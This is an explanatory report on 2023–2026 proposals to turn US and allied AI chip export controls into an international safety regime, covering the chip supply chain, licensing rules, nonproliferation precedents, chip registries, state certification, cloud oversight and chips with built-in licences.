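# Proposals to turn allied AI chip export controls into an international safety regime, 2023–2026

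## AI chips, export controls and the states that supply them

Since October 2022 the United States and a few of its allies have restricted exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make those chips, mainly to keep both from China. From 2023 on, researchers and think tanks began to propose using the same control over the supply chain to supply chips only to states that regulate dangerous AI development. Some want a registry of who owns each chip, some want licences or chips with built-in limits, and some have drafted treaties. All of these plans depend on who makes AI chips and what an export licence can do.

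### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used one in 2023 and 2024, and analysts now use it as a unit of measurement. In *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents.

AI chips are a small share of the industry's output, so a rule about them can exclude phones, laptops and games consoles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by nineteen researchers, puts them at less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

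Training a large model takes many AI chips because it requires so much arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). An H100 chip can perform at best around 10^15 of these per second, so one chip would need about 16,000 years. A hundred thousand chips would need two months at full speed, and real clusters run well below full speed. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into a few large sites and connect them with fast links. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

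The nineteen researchers consider compute (computing power used for AI) well suited to regulation because an outsider can detect, count and withhold it, and because very few firms produce the hardware.

### Who makes them

A designer lays out an AI chip's circuits. A foundry prints them on silicon wafers with lithography machines bought from another company. Memory makers provide stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which keep the processor supplied with data, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a common base.

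The design shares in the table come from Epoch AI. The fabrication shares come from the market analysts Counterpoint Research, as do the memory figures, which are from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The lithography entry is based on *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The packaging entry is based on a mid-2025 forecast by the trade publication DIGITIMES.

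| Step | Firms and shares | Home states | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing power; Google and Amazon, much of the rest | United States | Epoch AI |
| Lithography | ASML, sole maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that cutting-edge chips require | Netherlands | CSIS |
| Fabrication | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% (third quarter of 2026) | Taiwan, South Korea, China | Counterpoint Research |
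| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea, United States | Counterpoint Research |
| Packaging | TSMC's CoWoS process, about 72% of forecast 2026 capacity; similar processes, 28% | Chiefly Taiwan | DIGITIMES |

The fabrication figures cover all contract chipmaking, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production, because TSMC makes the processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In memory, SK Hynix's share fell 14 points in a year, but Samsung's rose by more than that, and South Korea's combined share grew from 79% to 83%.

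Packaging seems to be the least tightly controlled step in the chip supply chain. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that Intel is preparing its rival process for high-volume production in 2027 and that the Taiwanese firms ASE and SPIL have their own versions. DIGITIMES also lists the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor among the firms adding capacity.

China is also present at the other steps, with SMIC as a foundry and Huawei as a designer. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total for the five designers counted, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, a falling share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Smuggled chips would add to that share.

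No single state controls every step of AI chip production. The United States dominates chip design and makes many of the tools used in chip factories, but it relies on the Netherlands for lithography machines, Taiwan for fabrication, South Korea for memory and Japan for other equipment. These are the supplier states.

### How an export licence works

An American firm that wants to ship H100s abroad looks them up on the Commerce Control List, where AI chips carry the number 3A090 and computers containing them 4A090. The entry and the destination determine whether the firm needs a licence. If it does, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, and officials weigh the buyer and the intended use. Each rule sets a review policy for these decisions, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption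 of denial. AI chips bound for China have generally faced a presumption of denial, which CSIS describes as legally a licence requirement but a ban in practice.

The Bureau can also require a licence based on who the buyer is, through a blacklist called the Entity List, or on how the buyer will use the goods. Under a separate rule, American citizens and firms have needed a licence since October 2022 to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are wholly foreign.

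US jurisdiction also extends to goods that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under American controls if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The 2022 version for AI chips applies only if the seller also knows that the item is going to China or into a product bound for China. TSMC's factories use American tools, so the company needs Washington's permission to supply a Chinese customer with a sufficiently powerful chip made in Taiwan.

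### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its stated grounds are China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and surveillance that violates human rights. They do not include AI accidents or AI that escapes its developers' control. The rule covered AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Chip factories in China with American or allied owners got a case-by-case review, while nearly everyone else faced a presumption of denial.

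According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the 2022 rule covered chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips and leaving their computing speed almost unchanged. It could legally sell the resulting A800 and H800 to China, and hundreds of thousands went there. The Bureau later conceded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

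The Bureau of Industry and Security fixed the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link speed test, kept the total performance test and added one for performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. The density test catches small chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the new criteria covered many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips that aren't needed for frontier models. Any safety regime that relies on a threshold is likely to face the same contest with chip designers, who can build chips just below a published limit.

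The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau presumes approval for most of these countries but presumes denial for states under a US arms embargo, including China. A company with its headquarters or parent in an embargoed state loses the presumption of approval wherever it operates. The US government has revised the terms several times since.

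### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

American officials knew from the start that acting alone would work only for a while. Foreign toolmakers could replace American parts with non-American ones, and the foreign direct product rule would then lose its effect. Early in 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed on controls for chipmaking equipment. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July, under a foreign trade act of 1949. The Dutch rules took effect in September, under an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

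The Dutch and Japanese governments had announced their planned controls in March 2023, and Chinese firms stocked up on chipmaking equipment before the controls took effect. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China's imports of this equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan.

The allied controls were also narrower than the US ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict what Dutch or Japanese citizens did in China, blacklist particular buyers, or cover components for China's own toolmakers. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial. Accounts differ on how strict the Dutch controls were. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 Just Security article, describes a countrywide ban on the most advanced immersion lithography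 machines, while CSIS finds only list-based licensing. According to the article, older models effectively needed no licence until September 2024.

Legal powers explain part of the gap. CSIS surveyed the main allies and found that all of them can put AI chips and chipmaking equipment on a national control list. But none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and their end-user lists, where they exist, mostly concern weapons of mass destruction. Firms can therefore avoid controls legally. When Japan tightened licensing of certain chip materials for South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries there. A regime run jointly by the supplier states would thus have to rely on American law or wait for several parliaments to pass new laws. But CSIS does not accept that missing powers account for the 2023 delay, since both governments acted under laws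 they already had.

### The precedents

Four older arrangements recur in the proposals.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the Cold War arrangement through which the United States and 16 allies kept arms and dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) from the Soviet bloc. It was informal and voluntary, and its members shared lists of controlled goods and coordinated their licensing. The United States backed it by threatening, in the Battle Act of 1951, to cut off all aid to any country that let controlled goods reach the bloc. CoCom dissolved after the Soviet Union fell.

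The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. The members agree on a list of arms and dual-use goods to control, and each decides under its own law whether to license a sale. The founding document says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with help from imported civilian technology. Its 48 member governments, including China and Russia, follow common guidelines for nuclear exports. Since 1992 the main condition has been that any buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state must put all its nuclear material under international inspection. The group waived this condition for India in 2008. Chips are better suited to such controls in one respect, because some steps in their supply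 chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each dual-use product on the group's list has between 6 and 59, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

Those inspections are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that no material has gone missing from civilian use. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

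### Why CSIS authors wanted something new

The Wassenaar Arrangement adds an item to its control list only if every member agrees. After the invasion of Ukraine, this rule gave Russia a veto over controls that the other members wanted, and Just Security reports that Russia has blocked updates since 2022. Even in good conditions, adding an item can take up to three years.

CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written within weeks of the October 2022 rule, concluded that the United States needed a new coalition outside Wassenaar. Russia was one reason among several. Wassenaar cannot make its members comply, and they disagree about which civilian goods are dangerous enough to control. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, all important to the chip industry, are not members. The paper called for a broader group with a common list, shared information about exports and enforcement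 powers. Just Security's article revives the idea as a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

The purpose in both texts is to slow China's chip industry. Neither contains terms on which China could buy again.

### Denial and safety

A denial regime keeps a technology from named rivals, whatever they promise about its use. CoCom was one, and so are the American chip controls as they apply to China, since a Chinese company can't qualify for an H100 by running its laboratory safely. A safety regime gives access to any state that meets its conditions on conduct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a safety regime, although it exempts the five powers that already had nuclear weapons.

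Export controls meant to deny chips to a rival and controls meant to enforce safety conditions can use the same lists and licences. CSET describes export controls on chips as possible "nonproliferation tools" because the United States and a few democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips. To turn the first kind of control into the second, the suppliers would have to let China, a military rival, buy chips if it met the safety conditions, even though they justified the controls as a way to keep chips from its military. China would have to believe that the conditions were real and that the suppliers would honour them.

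A safety regime would also face a problem similar to Wassenaar's. It must include rivals to govern what they do, but rivals with a veto can stop it from working.

A design for such a regime therefore has to specify the order of steps. The allies could tighten their own controls first and let other states join later, or they could negotiate common rules with China before changing anyone's access. The design also has to specify who may join, and whether alliances, a supplier's interests or a test of conduct decides membership. Finally, it has to offer China and the other non-allied states something worth more to them than building or buying chips outside the regime. Many of those other states make no advanced chips and have little to bargain with.

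## Chip registers and certified jurisdictions, 2023 to early 2024

Before suppliers can reserve chips for states that handle AI safely, they have to know where the chips are and what the owners do with them. Most early proposals are therefore about keeping records. Only one, from August 2023, explains in detail how a state could earn or lose access to chips.

### Snapshots and a directory of owners

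In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023), then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, asked how a government could check that nobody had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules, without seeing the model or its data. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Shavit assumed that chip owners would break the rules only if they could hide it, and proposed checks on the chip, in the data centre and along the supply chain.

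A model in training is a very large set of numbers, called weights, divided among many chips. Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly halt the chip at random moments and save a copy of the weights then in its memory. It would also record a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact copy can produce. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. In Shavit's worked figures, each chip saves a copy about once every ten days.

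A snapshot means little on its own, so the developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors who found a fingerprint on a chip would ask for the matching transcript and rerun a few short stretches of the training to check whether they produce the same weights. They would do this on a small isolated cluster that both sides trust, so they could learn whether the run complied without seeing the raw data. A genuine transcript would show how much compute the run used, what kind of data went in and how the model scores on agreed tests.

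Shavit left the problem of forged transcripts unsolved. Researchers had already fooled earlier verification methods of this kind, and a state might be willing to use more computing power to forge a transcript than it used for the original run.

The scheme also fails if a developer has chips that the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit added a chip owner directory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, the range used for efficient training chips. A consortium of governments would count the chips there, follow the wafers through packaging and make the last known holder responsible for any that went missing. It would record each finished chip's number and owner, and owners would report resales and damage.

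Shavit suggested that if Washington and Beijing could agree on acceptable uses for controlled chips, and could check that Chinese companies kept to them, they might be able to prevent or reverse export restrictions. This would turn a denial regime into a safety regime, though the paper discusses the idea in only a few lines.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the forbidden run and kept a snapshot of it, so the number of inspections depends mainly on the run's share of all the chips in the pool. This makes the method practical for frontier runs but not for small ones. In a world with ten million H100s, a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP spread over a year would need about 4,000 of them, or one in 2,500. By Shavit's formula, about 6,000 random inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching at least one. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about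 77,000 inspections, and one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 2.4 million. Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the threshold, since a snapshot from before the threshold isn't evidence of a violation.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could police training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That was a distant prospect in 2023, but Nvidia alone would ship that much computing power in two and a half years at its late-2025 pace. A fixed threshold therefore needs more inspectors every year, but a threshold that rises with the largest runs may not.

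The controls would have other gaps. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were in use by 2023. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find some of them. The firmware also can't yet tell training apart from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once someone has trained a model illegally, anyone can copy the file without leaving a trace.

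### Registries against smuggling

Seven months later, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a much simpler registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They pointed out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Their registry would record this, but not what the chips compute. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of a licence with a presumption of approval, much as they already do for certain high-performance computers.

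Every two weeks the Bureau would draw chips at random from the registry and tell their owners to post them to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering, read the package receipts and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline would have to be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China or Russia. An owner who failed to produce the chip could face an investigation, a site visit or a temporary ban on further purchases.

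The calculation is similar to Shavit's but simpler. Let S be the number of controlled chips abroad, N the smallest number of smuggled chips worth detecting, and p the desired confidence. The number of inspections needed is ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S). With a million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and 90% confidence, that comes to 229, or about 460 a year if the inspections are repeated every six months. CNAS rounds this to one chip in 2,000 per year and estimates that a full programme would cost about $11 million, roughly 5% of the Bureau's 2023 budget. The burden on data centres looks small, since they probably replace around 100 of every 2,000 chips each year because of faults.

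The paper's goal is to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but these inspection numbers were chosen to detect the diversion of 10,000. A smuggler who diverted 1,000 would have only about a one in five chance of being caught in any six months. Ten times as many inspections would fix that, and the full programme could carry them out because it has capacity for 30,000 a year.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, studied the legal side in a report that it summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum before the 2024 US election. It expected a policy that would require manufacturers to register their chips and owners to report transfers. Registration would be fairly easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers, such as Google and Amazon, kept their chips and sold cloud access to them, so a registry that recorded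 only sales would miss those chips.

Requiring companies to report transfers is harder, because American law has precedents for making American organisations report where their military technology goes, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. Washington could extend the foreign direct product rule and threaten to cut off companies that did not report. Convergence Analysis expects that allies would resist this as American overreach. It also notes that a president could create the registry by executive order but would need Congress to fund it.

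### One chip's life

No single proposal follows a chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The table combines the designs of Shavit, CNAS and Convergence Analysis with one that Avital Balwit published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. (Balwit worked at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.)

| Stage | Who reports | What the registry records | What an audit can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
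| Fabrication | Foundry | Number of chips made | Production off the books |
| Packaging | Packaging plant and carriers | Each handover | Parts that vanish on the way |
| First sale | Chip vendor | Serial number and first owner | Chips that never reached the named buyer |
| Export | Exporter, under its licence | Country and end user | A chip that its owner can't produce |
| Use | Developer, data centre or both | Large training runs, declared in advance | A large run that nobody declared |
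| Resale | Seller | New owner | Secret resale |
| Disposal | Last owner | Loss or destruction | Suspiciously many "broken" chips |

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips and secretly sells 200 of them to a dealer who ships them to China. A random draw is likely to pick one of the 200 eventually, and the owner won't be able to post it. If the owner claims that the chips burned out, the unusual failure rate will prompt investigators to visit. But if the data centre instead keeps all 1,000 chips and rents them over the internet to a developer in China, it would pass every check of location and ownership, because each chip is where it should be and belongs to the right company.

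### From smuggling to safety rules

The purpose of the registry changes at the "use" stage. Inspectors looking for smuggled chips only need to confirm that a chip is in the right country, but those enforcing safety rules also need to know what it computed there. They must also cover chips in US states such as Texas and Virginia, which the CNAS registry leaves out because they were never exported.

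Balwit would require anyone with a large number of chips to register training runs in advance. The developer would describe the planned model, the safety measures, the previous model's test results and the planned tests. Regulators could verify this with Shavit's snapshots if the technology worked. Until then, they could immediately start having data centres report large runs and check customers' identities as banks do. Breaches would lead within weeks or months to fines, confiscation of chips or a halt to the run. Export controls come last in the plan, to keep chips in countries that enforce the rules. Balwit calls them a blunt tool and hopes that other countries would voluntarily enforce light rules that covered only the largest projects.

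Balwit also thought the United States could set this up almost alone, because American companies design the chips and the Netherlands and Taiwan would almost certainly cooperate. This seems too confident. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 were slower and narrower than Washington's, even though those governments only had to restrict some exports, which is a smaller request than supervising AI developers.

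A developer might try to avoid AI chips by linking ordinary computers. Balwit estimated that training GPT-3 this way would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros for a month, or 600,000 volunteers' computers for one night. The MacBooks would cost $24 million, while the original training probably cost between $4 million and $12 million. Balwit argues that such an effort would be inefficient and would involve so many people, or so much money, that ordinary intelligence work could probably detect it. This argument is persuasive for current frontier models, which are far larger than GPT-3. Splitting a run among several data centres full of AI chips is a more realistic way to hide it, but the directory of owners would still apply to those chips.

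A foreign government has little reason to send the US Commerce Department a list of its computers, but more reason to send one to a registry run by a body in which it has a seat. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and eighteen colleagues proposed an international registry in which every chip would have a unique identifier and every transfer would be reported. One treaty design from later in 2024 makes a registry its first phase. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds surprise audits, in which inspectors compare the registry with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases.

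Sastry and colleagues also considered a compute reserve. One or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They could refuse unvetted buyers. Other states would have a strong reason to join, since the reserve could be the main or only source of advanced chips. But it would be expensive, it would probably raise prices, and the chips would lose value in storage. It would also give member governments more control over an entire technology than societies usually allow officials to have.

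### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for which states should get chips, a question the registries do not settle. The twelve authors, from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, want states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would set minimum standards, audit each state's oversight of AI and certify the states that pass. Certifying companies and models would remain the job of national regulators.

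In the authors' sketch, a certified state would license AI models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. These data centres would account for every AI chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. Auditors would check whether the state had passed these rules and could enforce them. The authors expected the FLOP threshold to change, and it would have to, since training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute.

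Two trade bans would give the certificate its value. Members would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those states. After some lead time, the IAIO could make both bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with uncertified states would lose its own certificate.

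Normally each member of an agreement would rather leave it to the others to punish a violator, so nobody does. Under this last rule, the punishment is already in every member's law, and states would have to organise to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that the rule also makes the system more fragile. The system would take more political will to launch, and if a few large markets left, the others might stop enforcing it too.

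The import ban looks harder to apply than the export ban on chips. A customs officer can count chips but can't tell which model helped to design a car. Companies can also download a model trained in an uncertified state. The authors concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that trade controls would have to evolve. In practice, the export ban would probably account for most of the two bans' effect, even though the authors present it as optional.

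They also checked the bans against world trade law. Treaties allow restrictions that protect life and health, or a state's essential security, as long as they aren't arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A ban might still have to pass a "necessity test" at the World Trade Organization, which depends partly on whether a milder measure was reasonably available. They think bans based on agreed international standards would probably pass if the bans reduced the risks.

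### What it borrows from aviation, shipping and banking

The closest model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground planes, and it can bar every airline based in a country whose supervision falls short.

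Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and other countries' ports may detain or turn away ships from those that fail. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to combat money laundering, tests whether a state's laws achieve their purpose and publishes lists of states with weak controls. In all three cases an international body does the auditing while national governments control access to their own markets, and the IAIO would divide the work in the same way.

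Trager and colleagues cite these bodies' results as grounds for optimism. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft improved for many reasons, and Trager and colleagues note that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to be sure that compliance reduces it.

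Interests also differ between aviation and AI, since no great power gains much from unsafe airliners but one might gain a lot from training a model faster than its rivals. The paper acknowledges that the permanent members of the UN Security Council agree far more about aviation and nuclear proliferation than about AI.

### China and the poorer states

Trager and colleagues list China among the leading AI states and expect it, like the United States, to build a capable regulator of its own. They note that China already recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards, so it is used to this kind of arrangement. Their main worry is espionage, since a rival could use inspections to learn how the best laboratories train their models. They therefore propose certifying states, so that American officials would inspect American companies, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese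 ones, and the IAIO would see much less of either. The drawback is that each side would have to trust the other's regulator.

The authors prefer to pursue two tracks at once. A global summit would start work on a broad agreement, with six months to settle the regime's structure. Meanwhile, a smaller group could begin and admit others later. They suggest that having this group in place might make the broad agreement easier to reach. They leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with private bodies. Its board could reserve seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA's does.

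The offer to China is limited. According to a footnote, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, because other factors also determine the existing restrictions. China could therefore pass every audit and escape the import ban but still not get an H100. The chip controls could remain a way to deny China chips while serving as a safety regime for most countries.

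The IAIO would give poorer states more help. Many can't afford a technical regulator, so the IAIO would inspect companies for them on request, while they kept the power to punish. It would also help them build their own regulators. ICAO gave similar help after its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. The IAIO or a sister body would share safe AI technology, and states without frontier companies would have seats on the board.

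Chips alone may be of little use to many of these states. Sastry and colleagues point out that data centres also need specialists and large supplies of electricity and water, which many poorer countries lack. They think reserving chips for such countries would usually be a poor use of them for now. Setting aside part of the world's existing computing capacity for these countries at subsidised prices would be quicker.

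### An illustration: one state's choice

The following figures are invented to show how the incentive works. A state gets $3 billion a year of value from imported AI chips and earns $4 billion a year from exports that embody AI. If it dropped its safety rules, foreign developers who dislike oversight would bring in another $2 billion, but it would lose its certificate. How much this loss would cost depends on how many of the chips it could replace from other sources and how many of its export markets enforce the import ban.

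| Case | Chips lost | Markets lost | Total loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can replace 10% of the chips; 60% of its markets enforce | $2.7bn | $2.4bn | $5.1bn | Certify |
| It can replace 70% of the chips; 10% of its markets enforce | $0.9bn | $0.4bn | $1.3bn | Stay out |
| A rival that gets no chips either way; 60% of its markets enforce | $0 | $2.4bn | $2.4bn | Certify, narrowly |
| The same rival; 40% of its markets enforce | $0 | $1.6bn | $1.6bn | Stay out |

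The first state does much better by certifying, though that would change if another chip supplier appeared and most markets ignored the import ban. The rival has no chips to lose, so its decision depends entirely on the import ban. The ban is harder to enforce than the chip restrictions, and the rival might refuse to certify if a single large market stopped applying it. The example leaves out a state's own interest in avoiding an AI accident, which favours certification, and military advantage, which could easily matter more to a rival than $2 billion.

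### Military AI

The certificate covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They start with civilian AI because private companies build most of the leading models and because arms control is slow and often fails. They hope that methods tested on civilian AI will later help with military AI.

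But the same chips can be used for civilian or military work. Under this scheme, a state could import chips for its certified civilian industry and then move some of them to a military laboratory, where the IAIO's standards don't apply. Because certification doesn't cover military use, it gives Washington no reason to relax controls aimed at China's military. The authors suggest that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips, which might at least show when a large number had left civilian hands. They make this tracking optional, although supplier states may care about it most.

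### Oversight through cloud companies

Neither a registry of owners nor a certificate by itself deals with the renter in the Malaysian example. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focused on the companies that rent out computing power. These companies know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. With this and some technical data, they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and estimate how much compute it has used. They generally can't see what data the customer trains on without access to its files, though newer chips may eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

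The authors propose four jobs for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report and, in some cases, cutting off customers who break the rules. Cloud access has an advantage over chip sales here, because a cloud company can end it immediately, while a supplier can't easily take back a chip once it has shipped. Customers might try to stay under a threshold by dividing a run among several companies. To catch them, the companies would have to track the speed of computing as well as the total amount, and share some information with one another.

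President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this requirement to domestic customers and add powers to stop a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Cloud companies also need watching. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon had close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a provider may have good reason to overlook a breach. The paper suggests spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers themselves. A chip registry would also help, since inspectors could compare a company's declared data centres with the chips it had bought.

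If one country imposed these duties alone, customers could switch to foreign providers. The authors therefore return to the club proposal, citing Trager and colleagues. The United States and its allies would restrict chip exports to states that refused to supervise their cloud companies, much as access to American banks depends on compliance with FATF standards. The authors acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry and works only while the allies keep their lead in chips. Some governments might also advertise light oversight to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

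Foreign developers would also have reason to hesitate before letting an American or Chinese cloud company report on their training runs. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work on request, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to obtain data from more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. Heim and colleagues hope that technical safeguards could keep customers' data out of governments' reach. They also suggest that allied customers' records could go to their own governments instead of Washington, but offer no similar arrangement for China.

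## Chips with built-in limits, 2024 to 2026

Once officials license an export, the chip works for whoever holds it, and a registry can only show later that it has gone missing. Governable chips contain secure hardware that can report on their use or limit it, so a supplier could attach conditions that still apply years after the sale. The supplier could then sell to buyers it doesn't fully trust, which would help any plan to supply states outside the alliance.

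### How a chip checks its permission

When an AI chip with secure boot powers up, it checks the digital signature on its firmware against a key the manufacturer fixed in the silicon before running it, and it won't start if the check fails. An owner therefore can't install firmware that ignores the rules. The chip must also reject old firmware versions, since they may have known flaws.

Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm this from a distance. The chip signs a statement about its firmware with a private key that never leaves the hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The statement can include facts about use, such as the number of operations in a training run, without revealing the model or its data. Timing the chip's replies to servers in known places can also give its approximate location, a method that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses.

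An operating licence adds enforcement. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, like a machine that stops when the driver lets go of the handle. James Petrie explains the reason in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025): nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. Renewal takes four steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
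2. The owner passes the nonce to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The owner loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature and resumes or continues work.

An owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip, because the nonce would be wrong. The messages could travel on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

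A chip's licence can last for a fixed time or for a fixed amount of computation. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls the second kind offline licensing. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version studied at the research organisation RAND in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Petrie would put thousands of small switches on each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

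According to Ansari, the H100 already has keys fused in at the factory, secure boot and attestation. Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers' data, and they don't protect the chip from an owner with laboratory tools. As of April 2026, attestation also didn't cover jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training runs.

### An illustration: a thousand chips on conditions

In a hypothetical case, a company in a non-allied state wants 1,000 H100s for medical research. Under an ordinary export licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security can approve or refuse the sale. With governable chips, it could approve the sale on condition that the chips stay in one data centre and that the company reports their use every quarter and trains no model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Each operating licence would cover 90 days of work at full speed, or about 8×10^21 operations per chip.

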